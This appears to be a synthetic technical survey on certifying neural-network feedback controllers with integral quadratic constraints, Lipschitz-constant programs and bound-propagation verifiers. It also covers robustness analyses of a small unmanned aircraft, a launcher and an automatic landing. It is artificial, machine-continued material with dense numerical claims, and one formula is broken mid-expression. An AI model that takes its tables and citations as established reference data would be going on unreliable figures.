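The weights $a_i$ are positive and add up to one for any values of the numbers $\zeta_i$. Gradient descent adjusts the $\zeta_i$ together with the network, and the REN construction ensures that the network satisfies the current $\Pi$. The observer gain is $L=P^{-1}Y$. Mixing the products $Y_i$ instead of the gains keeps the conditions linear. The certificate holds at every training step.

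The experiment used a linear two-state plant with one measured state. The slope of the unknown $g$ reached 0.7 in size along one direction and was much smaller along the other. Virdis and colleagues computed 12 certificates with plain gain bounds and 12 with general multipliers, which can allow different gains in different directions. The table gives averages over five training runs:

| | Gain bounds | General multipliers | Both kinds |
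|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in fitting $g$ | $7.5\times10^{-2}$ | $1.1\times10^{-7}$ | $0.9\times10^{-7}$ |
| Certified $\beta$ | 1.0 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Gain allowed in every direction | 0.155 | 0.375 | 0.401 |
| Size of observer gain $L$ | 0.252 | 0.105 | 0.102 |
| Final estimation error | 0.052 | 0.0019 | 0.0018 |

The plain gain bounds capped the network's gain at 0.155 in all directions, so it could not represent $g$. The learned multipliers allowed the full gain of 0.7 in the one direction that needed it. Two ordinary networks without certificates had fitting errors of $1.5\times10^{-5}$ and $5.9\times10^{-5}$, although ordinary networks did better when $g$ had a very small slope.

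Much of the improvement came from using general multipliers rather than from learning the mixture. The best of six fixed certificates gave a fitting error of $1.9\times10^{-7}$, within a factor of about two of the learned result. But the six results differed by more than five orders of magnitude, and learning the mixture removes the need to guess which certificate to use. The certified rates are weak because the researchers set the upper limit $\beta_{\max}$ to 1. At $\beta=0.994$ the guaranteed distance takes about 230 steps to halve, and at $\beta=1$ the certificate guarantees only that it does not grow. A designer who needs faster convergence can set a smaller $\beta_{\max}$, which training cannot exceed.

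### Methods that need a final check

Other methods guarantee less during training. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* lets the controller's neurons feed one another in loops. After each training step, a projection adjusts the matrix connecting the neurons so that the absolute values in each row sum to less than 1. This ensures that the equation for the neurons' outputs has exactly one solution. It does not guarantee stability during training, so the designer accepts a controller only if it passes a final LMI test or a separate check of the operating region.

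The same paper proves that a small network can outperform every linear controller on the plant

$$x_{k+1}=1.5x_k+u_k,\qquad |u_k|\le1,$$

with $x_0$ spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$. A linear controller that respects the limit for all these states can have a slope of at most 1 in its first move, so at best it halves the state. Its expected total of $x_k^2$ is therefore at least $5/12\approx0.417$, even if it has memory. The law $u=-\mathrm{sat}(1.5x)$, which takes two ReLUs, brings every state within $\pm2/3$ to zero in one step and the rest in two. Its expected total is $13/36\approx0.361$. This law is itself a linear controller followed by a saturation. The comparison thus shows the benefit of letting commands saturate, which the linear controllers were not allowed to do.

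Shah and Cortés (2025), in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, put the networks in the plant model instead. Their model contains products of state and input, plus fixed networks already trained on data to represent the remaining nonlinear effects. If the LMIs have a solution, it gives a controller and an ellipsoid of initial states from which the loop is guaranteed to converge exponentially, with no controller training. The guarantee applies to the model with the fitted networks, so it does not cover their fitting error. In the four-state example, the reported ellipsoid does not fit inside the stated region of radius 0.08, though it would if 0.08 were the squared radius.

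*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* trains a controller and a storage function together. A gradient search looks for states, disturbances and uncertain signals that violate the dissipation inequality, and training corrects the violations it finds. The search can miss violations, so only a final check can provide a guarantee. This check uses α,β-CROWN, a program that splits a region into boxes and bounds the functions on each. It handles the known nonlinearities directly and uses quadratic constraints only for the uncertain component.

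The test system was a pendulum with limited torque. The table gives the certified area in the plane of angle and angular speed. In the first column, the certificate bounds the gain from a torque disturbance to the pendulum's state. In the second, it covers an actuator error of up to 25%.

| | Disturbance | Uncertain actuator |
|---|---|---|
| LMI with quadratic constraints throughout | 0.16 | 0.80 |
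| α,β-CROWN, same controller and storage function | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Trained storage function | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Trained storage function and controller | 12.5 | 8.1 |

The total improvement in the first column is a factor of 78, but changing the method of checking accounts for a factor of 51 and training for only about 1.5. The check also leaves out a small neighborhood of the origin and covers only a box whose size comes from sampled states plus a margin. If the sampling missed part of the region, the proof does not cover that part. Training and checking took 32 minutes in the first test and 115 in the second, compared with about two seconds for the LMI.

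## Computing time and tightness for large networks

The largest controllers that Yin and colleagues certified had 64 neurons. Many trained networks have thousands of neurons, and the full certificate has a row for each one.

Let $W_l$ be the weights of layer $l$, and let the diagonal matrix $\Lambda_l$ hold one unknown multiplier weight for each neuron in that layer. For a network with three layers, the incremental version of the certificate, which compares two runs of the loop, requires

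$$\begin{bmatrix} Q_{11} & W_1^\top\Lambda_1 & 0 & Q_{12} \\ \Lambda_1W_1 & -2\Lambda_1 & W_2^\top\Lambda_2 & 0 \\ 0 & \Lambda_2W_2 & -2\Lambda_2 & W_3^\top\Lambda_3 \\ Q_{12}^\top & 0 & \Lambda_3W_3 & Q_{22}-2\Lambda_3 \end{bmatrix} < 0 .$$

The $Q$ blocks contain the plant, the storage matrix $P$ and the constraints on any unmodeled dynamics. Each further layer adds a block to the diagonal, so 60 layers of 50 neurons give a matrix with more than 3,000 rows.

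Most of the matrix's entries are zero, but general-purpose interior-point solvers also work with its inverse, which is usually dense. Memory use therefore grows at least with the square of the number of neurons, and computing time at least with the cube. Memory can still be the first limit, because a slow run eventually finishes, while one that doesn't fit in memory stops. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) solved the full program for 60 layers of 50 neurons within their one-hour limit on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, but the run with 80 layers ran out of memory.

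Constraints that compare different times require far more computation. The off-by-one constraint adds one filter state per neuron, so for 3,000 neurons $P$ would have about 4.5 million unknown entries. The linear system that a general solver builds from them would take up about 160 terabytes. The methods below for deep networks therefore describe the activations only by inequalities that hold at each moment.

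### Replacing the network with one number

A test that takes much less computation describes the whole network by its incremental gain, which for a memoryless function is also called its Lipschitz constant. The matrix inequality for the small-gain theorem then has rows only for the plant's signals and the network's outputs, regardless of the number of layers.

Like every test based only on gain, it ignores the direction in which the network pushes. Take

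$$x_{k+1} = 0.8\,x_k + w_k, \qquad w_k = \varphi(-0.5\,x_k),$$

where $\varphi$ has slopes between 0 and 1. Each step multiplies the distance between two states by a factor between 0.3 and 0.8, so all trajectories approach each other. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most 0.5, but the plant alone has gain $1/(1-0.8) = 5$. The product is 2.5, and the small-gain test fails. The same gain bound also allows $w_k = 0.5x_k$, for which the state grows by 30% per step.

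The test also needs a tight Lipschitz bound. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices is the fastest way to compute a bound, but the overestimates from each layer multiply too. If each of 60 layers has norm 1.1, the product is about 300, even if there is no input that every layer amplifies.

### Programs for the Lipschitz constant

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large networks. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which computes an upper bound with a semidefinite program. It uses the matrix above with the plant removed: $Q_{11} = -\ell^2I$, $Q_{12} = 0$ and $Q_{22} = I$. If the inequality holds, the Lipschitz constant is at most $\ell$, and the solver minimizes $\ell^2$. As *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains,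 LipSDP treats activations as gradients of convex functions, a property Zames–Falb multipliers also rely on.

The function $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ shows the benefit. Its weight matrices both have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of norms is 2. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes in the two ReLU outputs when the input changes by $d$. Then

$$d^2 - (a-b)^2 = (d-a-b)^2 + 2a(d-a) + 2b(d-b) .$$

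The last two terms are nonnegative because ReLU has slopes between 0 and 1. The output change $a-b$ is therefore never larger than $d$, and LipSDP gives the bound 1. The bound is exact because $f$ has slope 1 between $-1$ and 0.

Syed and Hu (2025) write in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that LipSDP gives the tightest bounds among methods with polynomial-time guarantees, but that even its faster variants generally scale much worse than the product of norms.

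One way to reduce the cost is to split the matrix. With the plant removed, each layer's block touches only its neighbors, and such a matrix is positive or negative definite exactly when it is a sum of small matrices of the same kind, each covering two neighboring blocks. For instance,

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2&1&0\\1&2&1\\0&1&2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&2 \end{bmatrix},$$

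and both $2\times2$ parts are positive definite. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, used this chordal decomposition to speed up LipSDP without losing accuracy, and the advantage grew with depth. In a feedback loop, the corner block $Q_{12}$ links the last layer back to the plant, which makes the pattern less simple. Wang and colleagues tested a version for this case, Chordal-DeepSDP. It gave the same bounds as the full program but also ran out of memory at 80 layers, since the number of small matrices grows with depth.

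Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, process the layers one at a time. Their method starts with $\Xi_1 = -I$ and updates

$$\Xi_{l+1} = -2\Lambda_l - \Lambda_lW_l\,\Xi_l^{-1}W_l^\top\Lambda_l .$$

The matrix $-\Xi_{l+1}$ summarizes the first $l$ layers by showing how much the network's input must change to cause a given change in the output of layer $l$. Each step chooses $\Lambda_l$ by solving a small semidefinite program that also accounts for the next layer. Computing time grows in proportion to depth, but memory use does not grow with depth. Because later steps do not revise earlier choices, the bound can be looser than LipSDP's, though it was nearly as tight in tests. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces the small programs with a formula for $\Lambda_l$ and usually gives looser bounds. Syed and Hu developed other formulas that recover some of the lost tightness. Xu and Sivaranjani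 can handle a convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights at many positions, only by writing it out as a large ordinary layer. They leave residual networks, in which signals can skip layers, to future work.

EP-LipSDP keeps LipSDP's optimal bound but rewrites the semidefinite program as an eigenvalue problem. Gradient-type methods can then solve it with much less memory than an interior-point solver needs.

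### Tighter constraints for ReLU networks

The slope restriction $[0,1]$ covers many functions besides ReLU. For $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, LipSDP gives a Lipschitz bound of 2 because it allows both neurons to have slope 1 at the same time. Only one neuron is active for any nonzero input, so $f(x) = x$ and the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

ReLU outputs are never negative, so the product of two of them is never negative either. Write $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Then

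$$x^2 - (a-b)^2 = (x-a+b)^2 + 2a(x-a) + 2b(-x-b) + 4ab .$$

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so the gain is at most 1. Adding the fact that $ab \ge 0$ halves the bound. This inequality does not apply directly to differences between two runs, because one output can rise while the other falls.

*Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) derives constraints from such products. It also uses the fact that scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output equally, so an inequality can compare neurons after rescaling each one. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024), by the same group, describes every valid quadratic constraint for a layer of ReLUs. Besides ReLU, only the flipped ReLU $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$ satisfies them all, and no quadratic constraint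 can separate the two. A second complete set, for differences between two runs, can give tighter Lipschitz bounds than LipSDP.

Computing time grows quickly with network size because each neuron can be on or off, and every combination requires its own copositive matrix. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) notes that $N$ neurons require $2^N$ conditions, or about $10^{15}$ for a single layer of 50. Vahedi Noori and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition that a semidefinite program can check, and they demonstrate the improvement on simple examples. Even without the $2^N$ conditions, pairing all neurons in a 3,000-neuron network gives about 4.5 million products.

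### Splitting the certificate between plant and network

In September 2026 Wang and colleagues combined the Lipschitz methods with a test that keeps more of the interaction between plant and network. They split the large inequality into two smaller ones, connected by a quadratic expression $y$ in the plant's signals and the network's output. The first guarantees that $y is never positive for signals the network can produce, and the second that the storage function rises by no more than $y$, apart from the terms for disturbances and unmodeled dynamics. If both hold, so does the original certificate.

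For the scalar loop that failed the small-gain test, write $d$ for the difference between two states and $e$ for the difference between the network outputs. The choice $y = 1.6\,e\,(d+2e)$ works. It is never positive, because $e$ has the opposite sign to $d$ and at most half its size. With the squared distance as storage function,

$$(0.8d+e)^2 - d^2 = -0.36\,d^2 - 2.2\,e^2 + y .$$

The distance therefore shrinks at every step. The $de$ term in $y$ accounts for the direction in which the network pushes. The small-gain test is the special case without that term, where $y$ is a multiple of $e^2/\ell^2 - d^2$.

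The search for $y$ alternates between three steps:

1. Fix the part of $y$ that involves only the plant's signals, and use a Lipschitz method to choose the weights $\Lambda_l$ for all layers but the last.
2. Keep those weights fixed and optimize the rest of $y$, the last layer's weights and $P$ together.
3. Fix everything about the network and improve the part of $y$ from step 1, along with $P$.

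The matrix inequalities for the loop then depend only on the plant and the widths of the last two layers. With 50 neurons per layer, they have about 100 rows, however deep the network is. Wang and colleagues allow up to ten rounds. If these produce no certificate, the full inequality may still have a solution.

They bounded the incremental gain from a disturbance to an output. The first plant had one state, an unmodeled component described by two IQCs, and a network with 50 neurons per layer. Lower bounds are better, and each column is for a different network:

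| Method | 20 layers | 60 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 6.48 | 6.41 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Split certificate with EP-LipSDP | 6.51 | 6.46 | 6.49 | out of memory |
| Small gain with EP-LipSDP | 7.40 | 7.14 | 7.35 | out of memory |
| Split certificate with ECLipsE-GC | 7.75 | 7.03 | 7.88 | 6.92 |
| Small gain with ECLipsE-GC | 9.28 | 8.11 | 9.47 | 7.61 |

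ECLipsE-GC is one of Syed and Hu's variants. The original ECLipsE took more than an hour at 5,000 layers. The gap was wider with a five-state plant, 7.72 against 10.29 at that depth. Where the full program ran, the split certificate with EP-LipSDP stayed within 3% of the full program's bound for both plants. Running times were similar to those of the small-gain tests, but the reported times cover only one check at the final bound, not the search for that bound in steps of 0.01.

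The third test involved a 12 kg spacecraft approaching another in orbit. A standard linear controller flies it, and a tanh network with layers of 256, 256 and 2 neurons adds a correction. The thrusters' strength may differ from its nominal value by up to 5%. The bound on the gain from a thrust disturbance to the relative position and velocity was 1.15 with the full program, 1.23 with the split certificate and 1.79 with small gain.

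These certificates use the global slope restriction $[0,1]$, so they require each loop to be stable without its network, and all three loops are. An unstable plant would require local sector bounds, which Wang and colleagues do not use. The small-gain theorem can certify the plant in the first test only if the network's Lipschitz constant is below about 0.07. It certified that plant at every depth, so the networks in that test must react weakly to their inputs.

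They also show that trajectories can converge to each other without settling at a point. Their example is

$$x_{k+1} = (0.5+\beta_k)\,x_k + b ,$$

where the network's output is the constant $b$ and the uncertain gain $\beta_k$ alternates between 0.2 and 0.1. The distance between two trajectories shrinks by a factor of 0.7 or 0.6 at each step, and the certificate exists. But for $b=1$, every trajectory ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93. If at least one trajectory is known to converge to a point, the certificate implies that all of them converge to the same point.

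### Bound propagation and learned Lyapunov functions

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the verifier α,β-CROWN bounds a network's actual functions. Given a box of states, the program first encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions. For a ReLU with inputs between $l<0$ and $u>0$, these are

$$\alpha v \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(v) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

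The program works backward from the output, combining the bounds on the individual activation functions into one linear bound on the quantity of interest, such as the decrease of a Lyapunov function. This takes about as long as computing a gradient. If the bound is too loose, the program splits the box of inputs and tries again on each part, which is called branch and bound. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, a single split at zero makes the bounds exact.

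Li and colleagues argue that semidefinite and mixed-integer programs scale poorly because they make little use of parallel computing on graphics processors, which can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. Splitting boxes is also limited, because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of states. Halving every side of a box produces 16 parts with four states and 1,024 with ten, and each further round multiplies the total by the same factor.

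Unmodeled dynamics are harder to include, because bound propagation needs an explicit formula and a bounded range for every input. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, by Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, handles a gain bound that holds at every moment. It replaces the unknown component's output with $\theta\gamma v$, where $v$ is the component's input and $\gamma$ is the gain bound, and treats $\theta$ as an extra input between $-1$ and $1$. This does not work for a general IQC, which may not bound the output at every moment. In the paper's pendulum example, bound propagation certified a much larger area than quadratic constraints did, but checking the same controller took nine minutes instead of two seconds. After training, the verifier certified an area of 12.5 and a search for violations ruled out areas above 13.1, so the result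 was nearly tight.

Other methods make the Lyapunov function $V$ itself a network. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) use a ReLU network, which divides the state space into regions where $V$ is affine. In each region they check that $V$ is positive at the corners and use branch and bound to show that it decreases under the exact equations of motion. They prove that this verification problem is co-NP-complete, so every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

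Yarbrough and colleagues' largest system was a ten-state epidemic model without a neural controller, which took 77 seconds. Their largest system with a neural controller was a four-state robot arm, which took 53 minutes on a 64-core processor. Its network had four layers of 64 tanh neurons. Two other tools exceeded the one-hour limit on the arm, and a method based on α,β-CROWN stopped with an error. The proof of convergence covers only the level sets of $V$ that fit inside the box of states, although the paper describes the whole box as certified. A decreasing $V$ does not keep trajectories inside the box. For example, an arm that is at the largest permitted angle and still moving outward leaves the box immediately.

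Strict decrease is also hard to verify near the equilibrium, where the decrease goes to zero. Yarbrough and colleagues leave out states within $10^{-6}$ of the origin, and some competing tools leave out states within $10^{-2}$. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, point out that a proof with such a gap does not establish convergence to the equilibrium. Their $V$ is positive by design, so only the decrease has to be verified. Their mixed-integer program describes each ReLU exactly with an on-off variable, and they tested it on a pendulum and a path-tracking system. Quadratic certificates have no gap at the equilibrium, because a quadratic inequality that holds for large deviations also holds for small ones.

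The model can also introduce error. One stability benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of a quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof for this benchmark covers the quadrotor's equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

The table lists the largest closed loops that these studies certified for stability or a gain bound. For reachable sets over a fixed number of steps, Everett and colleagues applied bound propagation to a system with 270 states, far more than any in the table.

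| Approach | States in the loop | Neurons in the controller or plant | Unmodeled dynamics | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 5 in the plant | 3,000 | IQCs | all states |
| Split certificate or small gain | 5 in the plant | 250,000 | IQCs | all states |
| α,β-CROWN with a trained storage function | 4, including the controller's | 8 | gain bound at every moment | a level set inside a box |
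| Hyperlyve, with a neural controller | 4 | 256 | none | level sets inside a box |
| Hyperlyve, without one | 10 | none | none | a box of infection levels |

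## Use on aircraft, launchers and other physical systems

An aircraft or a rocket has many uncertain components at once. Engineers can compare its certificate with simulations of a more detailed model, or with flight data. Flight data are stronger evidence because they reflect effects that every model leaves out, but comparisons with them are rare. Palframan wrote in *Robust Control Design and Analysis for Small Fixed-Wing Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) that engineers had so far applied IQCs mostly to academic examples. The main difficulty was choosing bounds that represent the physical system without being too wide, while keeping the computation manageable.

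### A small unmanned aircraft

Mark Palframan, Micah Fry and Mazen Farhood at Virginia Tech carried this kind of analysis through to flight tests. They did the work partly because the US Navy's air systems command has to certify controllers for unmanned aircraft. According to Virginia Tech's *Robust Framework for Reliability Analysis of UAV Control Systems*, some of these controllers have little design documentation.

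Palframan analyzed the Telemaster, a small fixed-wing aircraft, with these uncertain components:

| Component | What the model leaves open | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, center of mass, moments of inertia | six constants, such as mass within 10% and inertia within 15% | constant real parameters |
| Aerodynamic forces and moments | six errors that vary over time, with limited size and rate | slowly varying parameters |
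| Control surfaces and engine | unmodeled linear dynamics, gain at most 0.05 (0.2 for the engine) | gain bound |
| Saturation and short delays | a loss of up to 10% of each command | time-varying parameters |
| Errors from linearizing and simplifying the model | unmodeled linear dynamics | gain bound |

The aerodynamic bounds came from flight data. Palframan compared the measured forces and moments with the linearized model's predictions, then discarded outliers because they implied unrealistic aerodynamics. The certificate therefore does not cover the largest errors in the data.

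Zames–Falb multipliers worked well for the saturation loop, but like the global sector bound, they cannot certify a plant that is unstable without control, as this one is. Palframan instead replaced the saturated command with $(1-\delta(t))u$, where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 0.1. This covers saturation only while the command exceeds the limit by at most about 11%.

The size of the problem was another obstacle, because the six constants enter the equations of motion in so many places that an exact description needed 2,498 copies of them. Palframan fitted a simpler model with 16 copies and added the fitting error, estimated on a grid of parameter values, as another uncertain component.

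The certified quantity was the gain from disturbances such as wind to the aircraft's position error. Palframan computed it for four controllers. For comparison, $\mu$-analysis, an older method for linear time-invariant uncertainty, gave lower bounds on the worst case:

| Controller | Gain without uncertainty | Lower bound on worst case | Certified gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 93.4 | 104 |
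| 2 | 9.11 | 27.8 | 43.1 |
| 3 | 5.93 | 19.4 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 3.60 | none found | none found |

For controller 3, the certified gain is at most 19% above the model's true worst case. Controller 4 looks best without uncertainty, but the solver found no certificate for it once the uncertainties reached 40% of their full size.

Palframan then ran 500 nonlinear simulations with each controller that included steady wind, turbulence, sensor noise and delays. Controller 4 was unstable in all of them. Of the others, controller 1 performed by far the worst, and controllers 2 and 3 performed much more similarly, as the certificates had indicated. The certificates did not predict the size of the worst simulated errors well.

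### Finding weak points and tuning controllers

Engineers can find out which uncertainties matter most by repeating the analysis with only some of them included. For controller 3, errors in mass, balance and the linearized dynamics raised the certified gain by 70%, actuator errors by 43% and aerodynamic errors by 39%. All three groups together raised it by 290%, far more than the sum of the separate effects, so testing them one at a time would have understated their combined effect. Among the aerodynamic errors, those in vertical force and yawing moment had the most influence and those in pitching moment the least. Measuring the first two more accurately would probably help more than measuring the pitching moment more accurately.

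The certified gain can also guide the design. Palframan turned controller 2 into controller 3 in four steps, which lowered the certified gain from 43.1 to 23.1. The gain without uncertainty rose from 9.11 to 9.44 over the first two steps, so a designer who looked only at that number would have rejected those steps.

### Comparison with flight tests

Fry, in *Robust Control Tools for Validating UAS Flight Controllers*, extended the comparison to five types of controller flying a racetrack-shaped course. The path's curvature became another uncertain parameter, so that one certificate covers every level path whose turns are wide enough. For the tuned version of one path-following controller, the gains were:

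| Source | Largest gain |
|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.74 |
| Flight test | 1.64 |
| Certificate | 2.82 |

The certified gain was 1.7 times the largest value measured in flight, while the gain in simulation reached less than half of that measured value.

The certificate would have been looser if it had allowed every disturbance of finite energy. Such a disturbance can concentrate all its energy at the frequency where the aircraft is most sensitive, which real wind does not do. Fry therefore described the disturbances with integral quadratic constraints too. A disturbance $d$ has to satisfy

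$$\int \hat d^{\,*}\,\Phi\,\hat d\;d\omega \ge 0 ,$$

where the matrix $\Phi$ expresses, for example, that wind consists of a constant part and turbulence with a known spectrum. With this restriction, the certified gain of the uncertain aircraft fell below the unrestricted gain of the aircraft without uncertainty. The choice of disturbances also affected which controller looked better: Fry reports that some comparisons reversed when the wind could be more general.

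Simulations indicated that one PID controller, a standard type that reacts to an error, its integral and its rate of change, was robust. The IQC analysis indicated that it was not, and the controller failed in a flight test. Fry and Farhood (2020), in *A Comprehensive Analytical Tool for Control Validation of Fixed-Wing Unmanned Aircraft*, conclude from numerous flight tests that the analysis reliably predicts loss of control. But one failure in flight can't be used to estimate how often the analysis would reject a controller that flies well.

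### Why simulation and certificates bound the worst case from opposite sides

A random simulation, also called a Monte Carlo simulation, draws values for the uncertain quantities, runs the model and records the result. The largest result from any number of runs can only equal the true worst case or fall short of it. A certificate covers all permitted components and disturbances, including combinations that may never occur, so it can only equal the worst case or exceed it. If both describe the same model and the same disturbances,

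$$\gamma_{\text{simulated}} \le \gamma_{\text{worst}} \le \gamma_{\text{certified}} .$$

A small gap shows that both results are close to the truth. A large gap does not show which one is far off.

*Measures and LMI for space launcher robust control validation* (2012) notes that estimating the probability $p$ of an event by simulation generally takes many more than $1/p$ runs, and that simulation may miss the worst case, especially with many parameters. An event with probability 1 in 10,000 has a chance of $(1-0.0001)^{10000}$, or about 37%, of never occurring in 10,000 independent runs.

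Flight results can violate this inequality because the real aircraft differs from the model. If Fry had measured a gain above 2.82, the model or the assumed bounds would have been wrong.

### A launcher and an automatic landing

*On Integral Quadratic Constraint Theory and Robust Control of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Fry, 2019) uses time-varying models to bound an aircraft's position after a Split-S, an aggressive diving maneuver. The method sets the output to zero at every step except the last, so all the output energy comes from the final error, and a bound on that energy directly limits the error.

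Biertümpfel (2021), in *Robustness Analysis of Linear Time-Varying Systems with Application to Aerospace Systems*, computed bounds at a chosen final time for a launcher climbing through the atmosphere. The European Space Agency (ESA) funded the work. The load on the launcher is the dynamic pressure times the angle of attack, and it must stay below a structural limit. The uncertain components were:

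- the distance from the center of mass to the point where the aerodynamic force acts, a constant known to within 20%, with a constraint for constant parameters;
- unmodeled dynamics of the swiveling nozzle, with a frequency-weighted gain bound;
- a delay of up to 22 milliseconds, with a delay constraint;
- changes in the launcher's dynamics when its thrust differs from the plan by up to 10%, again with a frequency-weighted gain bound.

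A thrust error also pushes the launcher off its planned path, so Biertümpfel included it as a disturbance of limited energy. The wind model for the load analysis used data from a flight of ESA's Vega rocket. Because the rocket's mass and speed change during the climb, the nominal system was linear but time-varying. Finding the best multiplier was then a nonconvex problem, so Biertümpfel used a heuristic search. The search may miss the smallest bound, but any multiplier that meets the conditions gives a valid bound for the linear model.

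Biertümpfel used the same method for an airliner-sized aircraft landing automatically in a crosswind. This table compares some of the bounds with the worst values from nonlinear simulations:

| Quantity | Certified bound | Worst simulated value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher load (pascal-degrees) | 223,200 | 130,400 | 1.71 |
| Launcher sideways drift after 95 s | 405 m | 147 m | 2.76 |
| Vertical speed at touchdown, headwind | 24.4 ft/s | 22.6 ft/s | 1.08 |
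| Distance from runway centerline, headwind | 14.5 m | 13.4 m | 1.08 |
| Sideslip angle at touchdown, tailwind | 17.2° | 11.1° | 1.54 |
| Bank angle at touchdown, tailwind | 11.29° | 11.27° | 1.00 |

The certified bound on the launcher's load was 84% of the structural limit, and the worst simulated load was 48%. Computing the load bounds took 10.5 hours on one computer, while the 675,000 simulations took 25 days of computer time. For the landing, computing ten bounds took 80 minutes, and the simulations took 640 minutes.

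No simulation exceeded its bound, but these bounds are not strict guarantees for the nonlinear vehicles. They rely on linearized models, and Biertümpfel chose the size of the added uncertainty to cover 8 sampled trajectories for the launcher and 200 sampled approaches for the landing. The two bank angles are so close that more simulations might exceed the bound.

Biertümpfel attributes the large gap for sideways drift mainly to running only 16,000 simulations. The gap may also arise partly because the certificate covers the most harmful wind within an energy limit, whereas the simulations used filtered random noise, which rarely takes that form.

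The certificate cannot replace simulation here because the landing requirements allow a certain number of violations. Checking those requirements takes probabilities, which a worst-case bound does not provide. Biertümpfel proposes using the bounds to adjust a design quickly before running the full set of simulations.

### Certificates without a comparison

For many systems, engineers have published a certificate or a method but no comparison with a test of the real system. One example is the docking spacecraft described earlier, which has a neural controller. In *Trajectory-based Robustness Analysis for Nonlinear Systems*, Seiler and Venkataraman (2023) bound how far a two-link robot arm can deviate from a planned movement. They linearize the arm's equations along the movement and do not bound the resulting error, so their result is approximate unless the deviations stay small.

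Engineers can also use measurements to check the model instead of the bound. *Integrated modelling of microvibrations induced by Solar Array Drive Mechanism* (2021) validated a satellite model with telemetry from orbit. It then used $\mu$-analysis to find a combination of parameters for which vibrations from the motor that turns the solar panels would violate the pointing requirement. The telemetry supports the model but does not show that this combination ever occurs.

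A certificate for the control equations does not cover programming mistakes or rounding in the onboard computer. *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) addresses this gap for controllers written in C. Ghost code is code added only for the proof. In the hovercraft example, it describes the uncertain vehicle, and the controller's code stays unchanged. The proofs cover both exact and floating-point arithmetic. For a small unmanned aircraft, the paper proves that the controller's internal state and output stay within computed ellipsoids, provided that its inputs stay within bounds taken from flight tests.

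### Software

Several toolboxes now set up the semidefinite program automatically. *IQClab* (Veenman, Scherer and colleagues, 2021) presents a toolbox for both analysis and controller design. Its developers work at the aerospace company SENER, the University of Stuttgart and ESA, which shows that the space industry is interested but not how often missions use the toolbox. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Integral Quadratic Constraints (iqc) Toolbox*, by Fry and others, covers stability, performance and reachable sets. The French aerospace laboratory ONERA offers an IQC library alongside tools for $\mu$-analysis (*Robustness analysis*).

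Users still need to check the results. Palframan found that two descriptions of the same aerodynamic uncertainty, with identical input-output behavior, could give different bounds. Solvers sometimes returned answers that violated the matrix inequalities, so Palframan tightened the inequalities slightly to leave room for numerical error.

### Learned controllers

As of December 2026, no neural controller with an IQC certificate appears to be in routine service on an aircraft, launcher or other physical system. *Improving Robustness and Safety of Planning and Control Algorithms*, a June 2026 Virginia Tech dissertation, uses reinforcement learning to train flight controllers for small aircraft against an adversary that changes the aerodynamic coefficients. It applies IQCs only to distributed optimization algorithms, not to these controllers, and leaves guarantees for the complete system to future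 work.
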